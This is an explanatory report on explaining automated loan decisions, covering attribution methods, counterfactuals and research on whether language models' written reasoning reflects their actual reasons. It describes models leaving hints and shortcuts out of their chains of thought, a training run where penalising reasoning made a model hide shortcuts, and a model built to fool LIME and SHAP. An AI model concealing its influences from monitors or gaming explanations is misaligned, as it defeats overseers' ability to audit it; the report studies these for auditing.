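Most models don't simply add up separate effects. In those models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single obvious way to divide the result. The usual solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Software starts with the average applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's figures one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average change:

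φⱼ = average over all orders of (output after switching input j − output before switching it)

The order matters even for the loan if the lender wants the shares in percentage points of risk. Switching income first raises the estimate from 5.0% to 7.0%, or 2.0 points. Switching it last raises the estimate from 6.4% to 9.0%, or about 2.5 points. The averages over all six orders are 2.3 points for income, 1.5 for employment and 0.2 for debt, which add up to the full four-point difference. In log-odds, income adds 0.36 in every order, so the Shapley values equal the shares in the table.

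The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs have 2³ = 8 combinations of average and real figures, and 20 have more than a million. SHAP, a popular software package, estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

LIME, another widely used method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

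### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual says what the output would have been had an input been different. Lenders usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. With the other figures held fixed, any one of these would have brought the applicant's estimate just below 8%:

- a monthly income of €2,685 instead of €2,400
- three years and two months in employment instead of one year
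- a debt of €1,020 instead of €2,300

All three statements are true of the model, but they would affect the applicant very differently. Someone who earns €3,400 and reads that €2,685 would have been enough will suspect a mistake. If the same person read the counterfactual about employment, they would go away and wait two years. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the data therefore protects people only if the lender can't pick whichever variation it likes. Showing the figures next to the counterfactuals would solve most of the problem.

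A counterfactual also tells people where they need to get to but not how, because acting on one input can change another, an objection summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). Suppose the applicant really did earn €2,400 and found a new job that paid €2,685. If the model counts time with the current employer, that input would drop to zero, the estimate would be about 8.5%, and the applicant would still be refused. The new job would have to pay about €2,820 for approval.

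In a complex model, the reversal may also hold only within narrow limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example from a decision tree trained on German credit data, where the suggested change works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account and has savings above 100 Deutschmarks. The paper argues that lenders should state such conditions along with the counterfactual. It also shows that a counterfactual is uninformative when small changes to the applicant's record can undo it and so can small changes to the suggested record. The lender's additive model doesn't have this problem, since every income above €2,685 leads to approval if nothing else changes.

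### How attributions go wrong

A share is always a share of the difference from something, and the lender has to choose what. The table above compares the applicant with the average applicant. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and that these people have an average income of €2,600, five years in employment and debts of €4,000. Their estimate is 7.8%, and the shares are quite different:

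| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +0.36 | +0.09 |
| Time in employment | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Debt | +0.03 | −0.17 |

Employment is now the leading reason, and the letter looks much better, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A US lender could defend either comparison, because the CFPB's interpretation accepts both kinds. Correcting the income would reverse the refusal whichever comparison group the lender uses, which is a good reason to give a counterfactual as well as an attribution.

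Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the leading reason for a decline changes with the comparison group. They simulated credit records with a known risk of default, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and calculated Shapley values for declined applicants by comparing each one with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant, instead of 50 at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did.

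One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account contributed +1.87 to the log-odds and credit use contributed −0.07. The similar applicants all had late payments too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, credit use contributed the most, at +1.14, and the overdue account's contribution fell to +0.61. This case isn't typical, because the researchers picked it for the size of the change.

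Overlapping inputs cause a different problem. If the lender's model used both monthly and annual income, training might split the weight equally between them. Each would then have a share of +0.18, and employment, with +0.24, would become the leading reason, even though every applicant's score would stay the same. The lender can avoid this by treating related inputs as one group. Sudjianto and Burakov do so with credit limit, balance and the percentage of the limit in use, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. But the group's share doesn't show which of the three figures the lender should name in its letter.

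Grouping doesn't help when two inputs matter only in combination. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values as reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. In an example Shanklin and colleagues used to examine it, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

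Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also incomplete. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and this applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that how to rank factors has to depend on the purpose of the letter. For a refusal letter, helping people find errors seems the more important purpose, because only the applicant is likely to know that a figure is wrong.

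### When methods disagree

Two methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom said they had often run into this. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

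The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They measured, among other things, how many top inputs two methods shared and whether the methods ranked them in the same order. One dataset, COMPAS, holds records of defendants whom a commercial algorithm of the same name had scored for risk of reoffending. On these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 inputs, compared with seven in COMPAS. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

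Two methods can disagree and both be correct. On the lender's model, a simple version of LIME would return the weights, which are −0.45 for each €1,000 of income, −0.06 for each year of employment and +0.10 for each €1,000 of debt. Ranked by size, debt is second among the weights but last among the Shapley values, at +0.03. The weights describe how sensitive the model is to each input, while the Shapley values describe how this applicant differs from the average, which is the information a refusal letter needs.

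Nobody can check the answers by hand like this on a complex model, and practitioners have little to guide them. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. A lender could run several methods and send whichever reason was least likely to cause a complaint. To prevent this, it should fix the method and the comparison group before it makes any decisions, and record both in its configuration bundle.

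*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree. The lender would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

A dishonest lender could exploit the methods more directly. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that hides a factor from both LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model by feeding it artificial records, many of which look unlike any real applicant. Their model uses a forbidden factor, such as race, when a record looks real and a harmless factor when it looks artificial, so the harmless factor appears in the explanation.

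An auditor who has only the explanations would probably miss this trick. An auditor with access to past decisions could compare real applicants with similar finances but different races, and one with the model's files could look for the component that separates real records from artificial ones. The trick requires deliberate fraud, so it is more a reason for regulators not to accept attributions as proof of compliance than for honest lenders to stop using them.

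### Using a model that explains itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. Her main argument is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get false reasons, and nobody knows which applicants they are.

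Rudin also argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit files, once analysts have prepared the data carefully. On the COMPAS data, a few short rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the commercial score. She also warns that mistakes in the inputs to complicated scores, such as the misread income, are hard to notice because the people who use the scores can't easily recalculate them.

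The most common reply is that complex models are sometimes more accurate, because they detect combinations that a simple model misses. A traditional scorecard, for example, gives each age of credit file a fixed value, whatever the rest of the file contains. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, that value moved the score in the right direction for only 28% of the records where the file's age made a material difference. But the researchers built this pattern into their simulated population, so the result doesn't show how common such patterns are among real borrowers. Once analysts know about a combination, they can add it to a simple model as an extra term.

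Another reply is that a simple model doesn't necessarily help people use it better. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which supposedly interpretable models could make people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes. Rudin's argument also doesn't apply to every task. A points table can't read a scanned bank statement, so the lender would still need a language model or a person to extract the income.

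For the scoring step, Rudin has the better case. A lender that wants to use a black box should have to show that the gain in accuracy justifies less certain reasons, and on ordinary credit data it may well find hardly any gain. With an additive model, the lender still has to choose a comparison group, but it doesn't have to approximate each feature's share of the score, and anyone with the weights can check those shares.

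The lender in the example already had such a model and still sent a misleading letter. The language model that drafted the letter received the application data and the refusal, but not the shares, so it had no way to know which factor mattered most. The lender's software could have calculated them in a fraction of a second and put them into fixed wording:

"The main reason for our decision was your monthly income, which we estimated at €2,400 from your bank statements. The second reason was your length of employment, which is one year. If your income had been at least €2,685, we would have approved the loan. If our estimate is wrong, please tell us."

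## How far a language model's written reasoning gives its actual reasons

The lender can calculate why its scoring model returned 9.0%, because that model is a short formula. It has no such formula for the language model that read €2,400 from the bank statements, but it can get written reasoning from that model. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and nearly all will give reasons when asked.

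Suppose the language model had written this on 3 March before it returned the income: "There are two regular payments, €2,400 from one employer and €1,000 from another. The monthly salary is the larger one." An investigator who found this in the log would soon suspect the words "monthly salary" in template 12, and the replay showed that they would be right. But experiments since 2023 have found that written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, so the lender can't assume that such a passage gives the real reason.

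### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and continues from that text, so the reasoning can affect what it answers. An explanation requested after the answer can't have affected it, since the model generates that explanation as new text to fit the question, the answer and the request. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the two as separate forms of explanation and warns that either can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its output.

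Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it partly relied on memorised approximations, such as the result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, adding the digits and carrying the one.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. Other companies have since done the same with some of their models. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the sentence an investigator needs. For example, "I identified the applicant's salary from the statements" would be a fair summary of the reasoning above, but it omits the second payment.

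| Text | When the model writes it | Could it have affected the answer? | Can the lender log it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the answer | Yes | Yes, if the lender runs an open-weight model itself or the provider returns the raw text |
| Summary of the reasoning | During or after the reasoning | No | Only if the provider offers one |
| Explanation on request | After the answer | No | Yes, along with the question and the time someone asked it |

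Some providers also return encrypted reasoning, which a customer can send back with its next request but can't read. The lender could store this reasoning but would need the provider's help to use it as evidence.

Each decision record should state which kind of text it contains. If a field is labeled only "reasoning", an auditor may mistake a provider's summary for the raw text, or an explanation from July for something the model wrote in March.

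### What makes an account faithful

A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require it to identify the important causes and describe correctly how they led to the answer. They break this down into four conditions, which are easier to follow with the invented reasoning about the two payments:

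- Causal relevance: the steps make a difference. If the model would return €2,400 even after someone changed "two regular payments" to "one regular payment", that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning. This condition fails if the model copied €2,400 from a note elsewhere in the prompt and wrote an argument to match.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes every critical cause. If the model chose the larger payment partly because it came first on the page, the text should mention this.
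- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards, such as correct logic. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then describe bad reasoning.

Researchers test these conditions in two main ways. They can change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, which mainly tests completeness, or change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly, which tests relevance and dependence.

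### The first experiments

Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test of the first kind in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They put worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt, with the right answer always in the same position. The models then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

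In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' chains of thought and then had the models answer. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If an answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake in the middle should usually carry through to the answer. How often this happened varied widely between tasks, so a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the answer switched to that option, they treated the hint as the cause and checked whether the chain of thought disclosed it:

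disclosure rate = answers that the hint changed and the reasoning disclosed it ÷ all answers that the hint changed

When the models used a hint in the prompt to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a longer account isn't necessarily more complete.

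### Larger studies in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this design in March with 12 open-weight models from nine families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a statement that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

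Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords such as "professor". This is a cruder measure, but it shows how much depends on which text someone reads. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reasoning disclosed the hint, according to the judge | Reasoning contained a keyword | Final answer contained a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
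| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young interprets the difference between the last two columns as systematic suppression. A more ordinary explanation may be that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a lender that stored only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have no trace of the hint, even though the reasoning usually mentioned it.

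Disclosure also varied with the kind of influence. The judge found it in 79.4% of cases where the hint came from unauthorised access, but in only 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. This is worrying for lending, where the likely influences are more like the last two. A loan agent might follow a branch manager's comment or a previous refusal in the file without mentioning it in its reasoning. The number of parameters a model used for each token barely predicted its disclosure rate.

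These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count disclosures. Young's second method counted certain phrases as disclosure without further checks, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% by the judge's count. A model might write "the professor believes it is C, but let me work it out" and then construct an argument for C. The second method would count this as disclosure, even though the reasoning wouldn't show how much the opinion influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and the hosted model may have changed between the two studies.

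*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) covered 11 models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Under ordinary instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned a misleading hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had only 57 trials. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out.

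That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 20.7% includes trials where the model ignored the hint and so had little to disclose. The hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so a model could find it by rereading, and the question encouraged a yes. Mehta acknowledges this last problem. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. It lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint and denied it afterwards, but the reported share of yes answers leaves room for only about 33 denials. The discrepancy may arise because the follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it.

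Mehta's attempts to get fuller reasoning are more useful to a deployer. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Telling them to check for and report hints raised the rate to between 85% and 100%, but models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Some of these may be counting errors, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints" as a report. In a separate comparison, the instruction was associated with a fall in accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed misleading hints more often. A lender that adds "disclose everything that influenced you" to its prompt may therefore get longer lists of influences and worse decisions.

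### Which steps matter

Even if every sentence in a chain of thought is true, a reader may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this in September on small Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly using maths problems. They stopped the reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share:

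importance = share reaching the original answer with the step − share without it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two sentences look equally important, but the share didn't change after the first. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the share by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model in its ordinary mode, fewer than 2% of steps in the main test set were consequential. They then asked other language models to find these steps from the text alone. The best model did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of what the measurements would have allowed. Models trained for the task did much better when the original answer was wrong, but still did poorly when it was right.

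In another experiment, researchers added a hint to 100 moral questions. The share of chains of thought with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, because the hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

A model may still need a step that has no measured importance. For example, if it would reliably work out a subtotal anyway, writing the subtotal down doesn't change the expected answer, even though the model may need it to get there. The models tested were also small, and the larger ones that companies use may behave differently. The safest lesson for an auditor is not to assume that the most convincing sentence in a log gives the actual reason for a decision.

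### Explanation or useful evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought on its own shouldn't count as an explanation. Besides following undisclosed hints, models sometimes make a mistake in the reasoning and continue as if they had never made it. For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so some of its reasoning must have happened outside the text. In other cases the model reaches the right answer through a memorised shortcut but writes out a conventional method.

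Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on them as a true account of what a model was doing. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are approximate. Barez and colleagues still recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasons tests that claim separately.

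Other researchers think the experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that an account that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but not false. For example, a model might work through the chemistry it describes and also use the professor's opinion, which it doesn't mention, to choose between two options.

How much an incomplete account of the model's reasoning helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. An account that mentions both payments is still very useful for working out how the model arrived at €2,400. But it may not help an auditor find out whether the applicant's nationality affected the result, because the omitted part may be the only part relevant to that question.

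Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete without writing anything down. For longer problems, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that chains of thought greatly improve results in maths and logic but often add almost nothing on MMLU, the source of many questions in the hint experiments. Those experiments may therefore have tested reasoning mostly where the models didn't need it.

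This is a good argument, and the lender can apply it to its own tasks. Picking one of two salaries is easy, and the replay suggests that the model can do it without written reasoning, so its account of that choice would deserve little trust. Adding up 14 irregular payments from a self-employed applicant is harder. If the model wrote out a running total that matched its final figure, it probably used those written steps to reach the figure. Even then, the steps might not show why the model left out a fifteenth payment.

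The argument could also weaken as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report in September that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If the report is right, some tasks that once required written reasoning may no longer require it.

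### How training can widen the gap

Companies train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the training doesn't directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached it. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a high score. The models learned to do this, but an acknowledgement of it appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

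If the score also depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can become an even less reliable guide to the model's actual reasons. Suppose a company penalises any chain of thought that mentions a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and both get the same score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose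 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that number rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, it would take 126 by the end. The number it didn't disclose would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it disclosed would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

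In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

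A lender can make a similar mistake by instructing a model never to mention nationality in its reasoning. The word may disappear from the log while nationality continues to affect the output. Models also differ in how well they follow instructions about their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

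### What a logged chain of thought is evidence of

A raw chain of thought in a tamper-evident log is strong evidence that the model generated that text before it answered. It can also help show what information the model received. If the reasoning mentions a payment of €1,000 from a second employer, the conversion from PDF to text almost certainly preserved it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the payment, the conversion may have lost it, or the model may have left it out.

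An auditor still has to check any reason that a model gives in its written reasoning. The reason is more credible if the model probably needed that step to reach its answer. Auditors should also take it seriously if it reveals something improper without being asked, because training and instructions usually favour respectable reasons. If a model writes "The applicant's surname suggests a recent immigrant, so the income may be unstable", the auditor should investigate at once, even though the sentence doesn't prove that the surname changed the result.

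The absence of a reason is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant's nationality affected an output, and then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. If the model discloses such influences 25% of the time and never mentions them otherwise, the chance becomes

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 16%

The log gives the auditor almost no evidence. With a disclosure rate of 90%, the same omission would reduce the chance to about 2%, but nobody knows the disclosure rate for this lender. The published rates come from multiple-choice questions with artificial hints, and the three studies from 2026 didn't test Gemini 4 or OpenAI's Astra models. The lender could estimate a rate by adding known hints to fictional applications, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changed.

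The lender also has to check which step the reasoning belongs to. Suppose the language model that drafted the refusal letter had written in its reasoning, "The applicant has been employed for only one year, which is a common reason for refusing a loan." This could faithfully explain how the model chose its wording, but it would not be evidence of why the lender refused the loan, because the drafting model took no part in that decision.

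## Testing whether a stated reason drove a particular output

In a variant of the loan case, the lender has no scoring model. A language model reads the whole application, recommends a refusal, and gives "short employment history" as the reason. The lender can't calculate how much each fact contributed to this recommendation, and models' stated reasons are wrong often enough that it can't simply accept this one. But the lender can test the stated reason. If one year in employment led to the recommendation, the model should recommend refusal less often when the application shows a longer job history.

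### Altering one fact at a time

Anyone who can still send prompts to the model can run this test:

1. List the stated reasons and any unstated ones that someone suspects. Here the lender suspects the postcode, which can stand in for wealth or ethnicity.
2. Define the outcome before running anything, for example "the output recommends refusal", so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the results.
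3. Make copies of the original prompt and alter one fact in each, everywhere it appears.
4. Run the original and every copy many times with the recorded model snapshot and settings, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
5. Compare how often each version leads to a refusal.

The lender runs each version 200 times and gets these invented results:

| Application | Refusals in 200 runs | Fall in the refusal rate | 95% interval |
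|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 180 (90%) | | |
| Six years in employment instead of one | 172 (86%) | 4 points | About −2 to 10 |
| Another postcode | 96 (48%) | 42 points | About 34 to 50 |

The interval for two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For employment, this gives an effect of 4 points, plus or minus about 6, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 10 points. The lender would need about 2,000 runs of each version to reduce the margin to 2 points. The postcode result doesn't need this extra precision. For this applicant, the reason the model stated had at most a modest effect, and its explanation omitted postcode, which had a large effect.

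That still doesn't prove that the postcode decided this particular refusal. In 100 runs with each postcode, the lender would expect 90 refusals with the original and 48 with the other. At least 42 of the 90 refusals depend on the postcode, because at most 48 would also occur with the other one. At most 52 depend on it, because only 52 runs with the other postcode end in approval. So the chance that the applicant's refusal depended on the postcode is roughly between 47% and 58%. The same calculation for employment gives 4% to 16%.

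Some providers also report the probability of each token. If the model gives its recommendation first, the lender can read the refusal probability from a single run and detect effects too small to show up in 200 runs. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning in that run, so the lender still needs many runs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure in *Would this change your answer?*. Their software looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, and an AI investigator then tries 10 to 15 edits, usually with 30 responses to each. The investigator's fees are about $2 per investigation. In one case, a small Qwen model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the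 show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A lender should therefore test the order of the documents in a file as well as their contents.

### How altered inputs can mislead

An output can depend on a combination of facts. In another investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming both to neutral letters cut the errors to 1 in 30, and renaming either one alone removed most of them. Someone who renamed only "max" would have concluded that this name caused the errors by itself, when they usually occurred only if both names were present.

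One fact can also hide another. Suppose the lender alters both the postcode and the length of employment, and the model refuses in 30 of 200 runs:

| | One year in employment | Six years in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Original postcode | 90% refused | 86% refused |
| Another postcode | 48% refused | 15% refused |

With the other postcode, longer employment lowers the refusal rate by 33 points. The lender would therefore be wrong to report that employment is irrelevant to the model. Employment has little effect with the original postcode because that postcode almost determines the outcome by itself. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, with ten facts making 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the stated reasons and the facts that had large effects on their own.

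An alteration can also create an implausible applicant. Six years in employment looks strange for a 20-year-old, and a new postcode may conflict with bank statements full of purchases in the old town. The model might then be responding to the contradiction. Even if a new postcode contradicts nothing else in the application, it changes what the model can infer about rents, local incomes and ethnicity all at once. To separate these effects, the lender would have to try several postcodes, including some with similar incomes but different ethnic makeup.

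Karvonen and colleagues ran into these problems when they checked their edits. They discarded about a tenth because the edit had changed more than one thing, and roughly another tenth because the result disappeared when a second agent made the same change in different words. A useful safeguard is to also test an edit that should not affect the decision, such as a new application number. If that edit moves the refusal rate by 15 points, a similar shift from any other edit is weak evidence that the edited detail mattered.

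Testers can only detect the influence of factors they alter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations, and applies it to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The search compares pairs of decisions, made with and without a change to the factor, and counts how many flip in each direction. If the factor has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

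If the lender tests 20 irrelevant facts at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses in its search, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. A fall from 90% to 83% would be significant at 5% but not at 0.25%, while the postcode result would easily pass both thresholds. The lender could also use the first round to find promising results, then retest them with fresh runs.

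### Tracing the computation inside the model

People who have a model's weights can alter not only its input but also its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Position*. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The researcher runs the Paris sentence again, but replaces the activations at one word and one layer with those from the Rome sentence. If the answer becomes "Italy", that location carried the information about which city the sentence named.

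For the loan, the researcher would use the two versions of the application that differ only in postcode. The original leads to refusal 90% of the time and the other 48%. Suppose that copying the activations at the postcode, in an early layer, lowers the original's rate to 52%. The patch then accounts for

(90 − 52) / (90 − 48) = 38/42, or about 90% of the effect

The researcher can follow the information towards the answer by repeating the patch at later layers and other words. This method has two weaknesses. A patch can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. The model may also hold the same information in several places, so patching one of them may change nothing even though it normally affects the answer.

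Patching tests one location at a time, while an attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, maps many steps in the processing of one prompt. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the weak links to leave a readable diagram. To test the diagram, they suppress some of the features in the original model and check that the output changes as predicted.

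This is how Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add 36 and 59 by the school method it described. In the graph, one path estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95.

Changing the inputs would have been unlikely to expose this mismatch. If someone changes 36 to 37, the method the model described and the one it used both give 96. The explanation also described a correct way to add, and the answer was right. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human text and to perform it by whatever method training favoured, so the mismatch needn't involve any attempt to deceive.

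Attribution graphs are far from ready for routine use on loan files. The graphs are computed on a substitute model that only approximates the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that they gained satisfying insight from them for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours, and three bank statements contain far more text than that.

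### Whether the reasoning and the answer share concepts

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested written reasoning by intervening inside the model. They had each model answer a question directly and then again after writing a chain of thought. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a small number of features, listed the concepts active at the point of answering in both runs. The researchers then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured the effect:

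Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the same answer without the shared concepts

A large drop means the answer depends on concepts that are also active after the reasoning. A drop near zero suggests the reasoning may be a justification added to an answer that had other causes.

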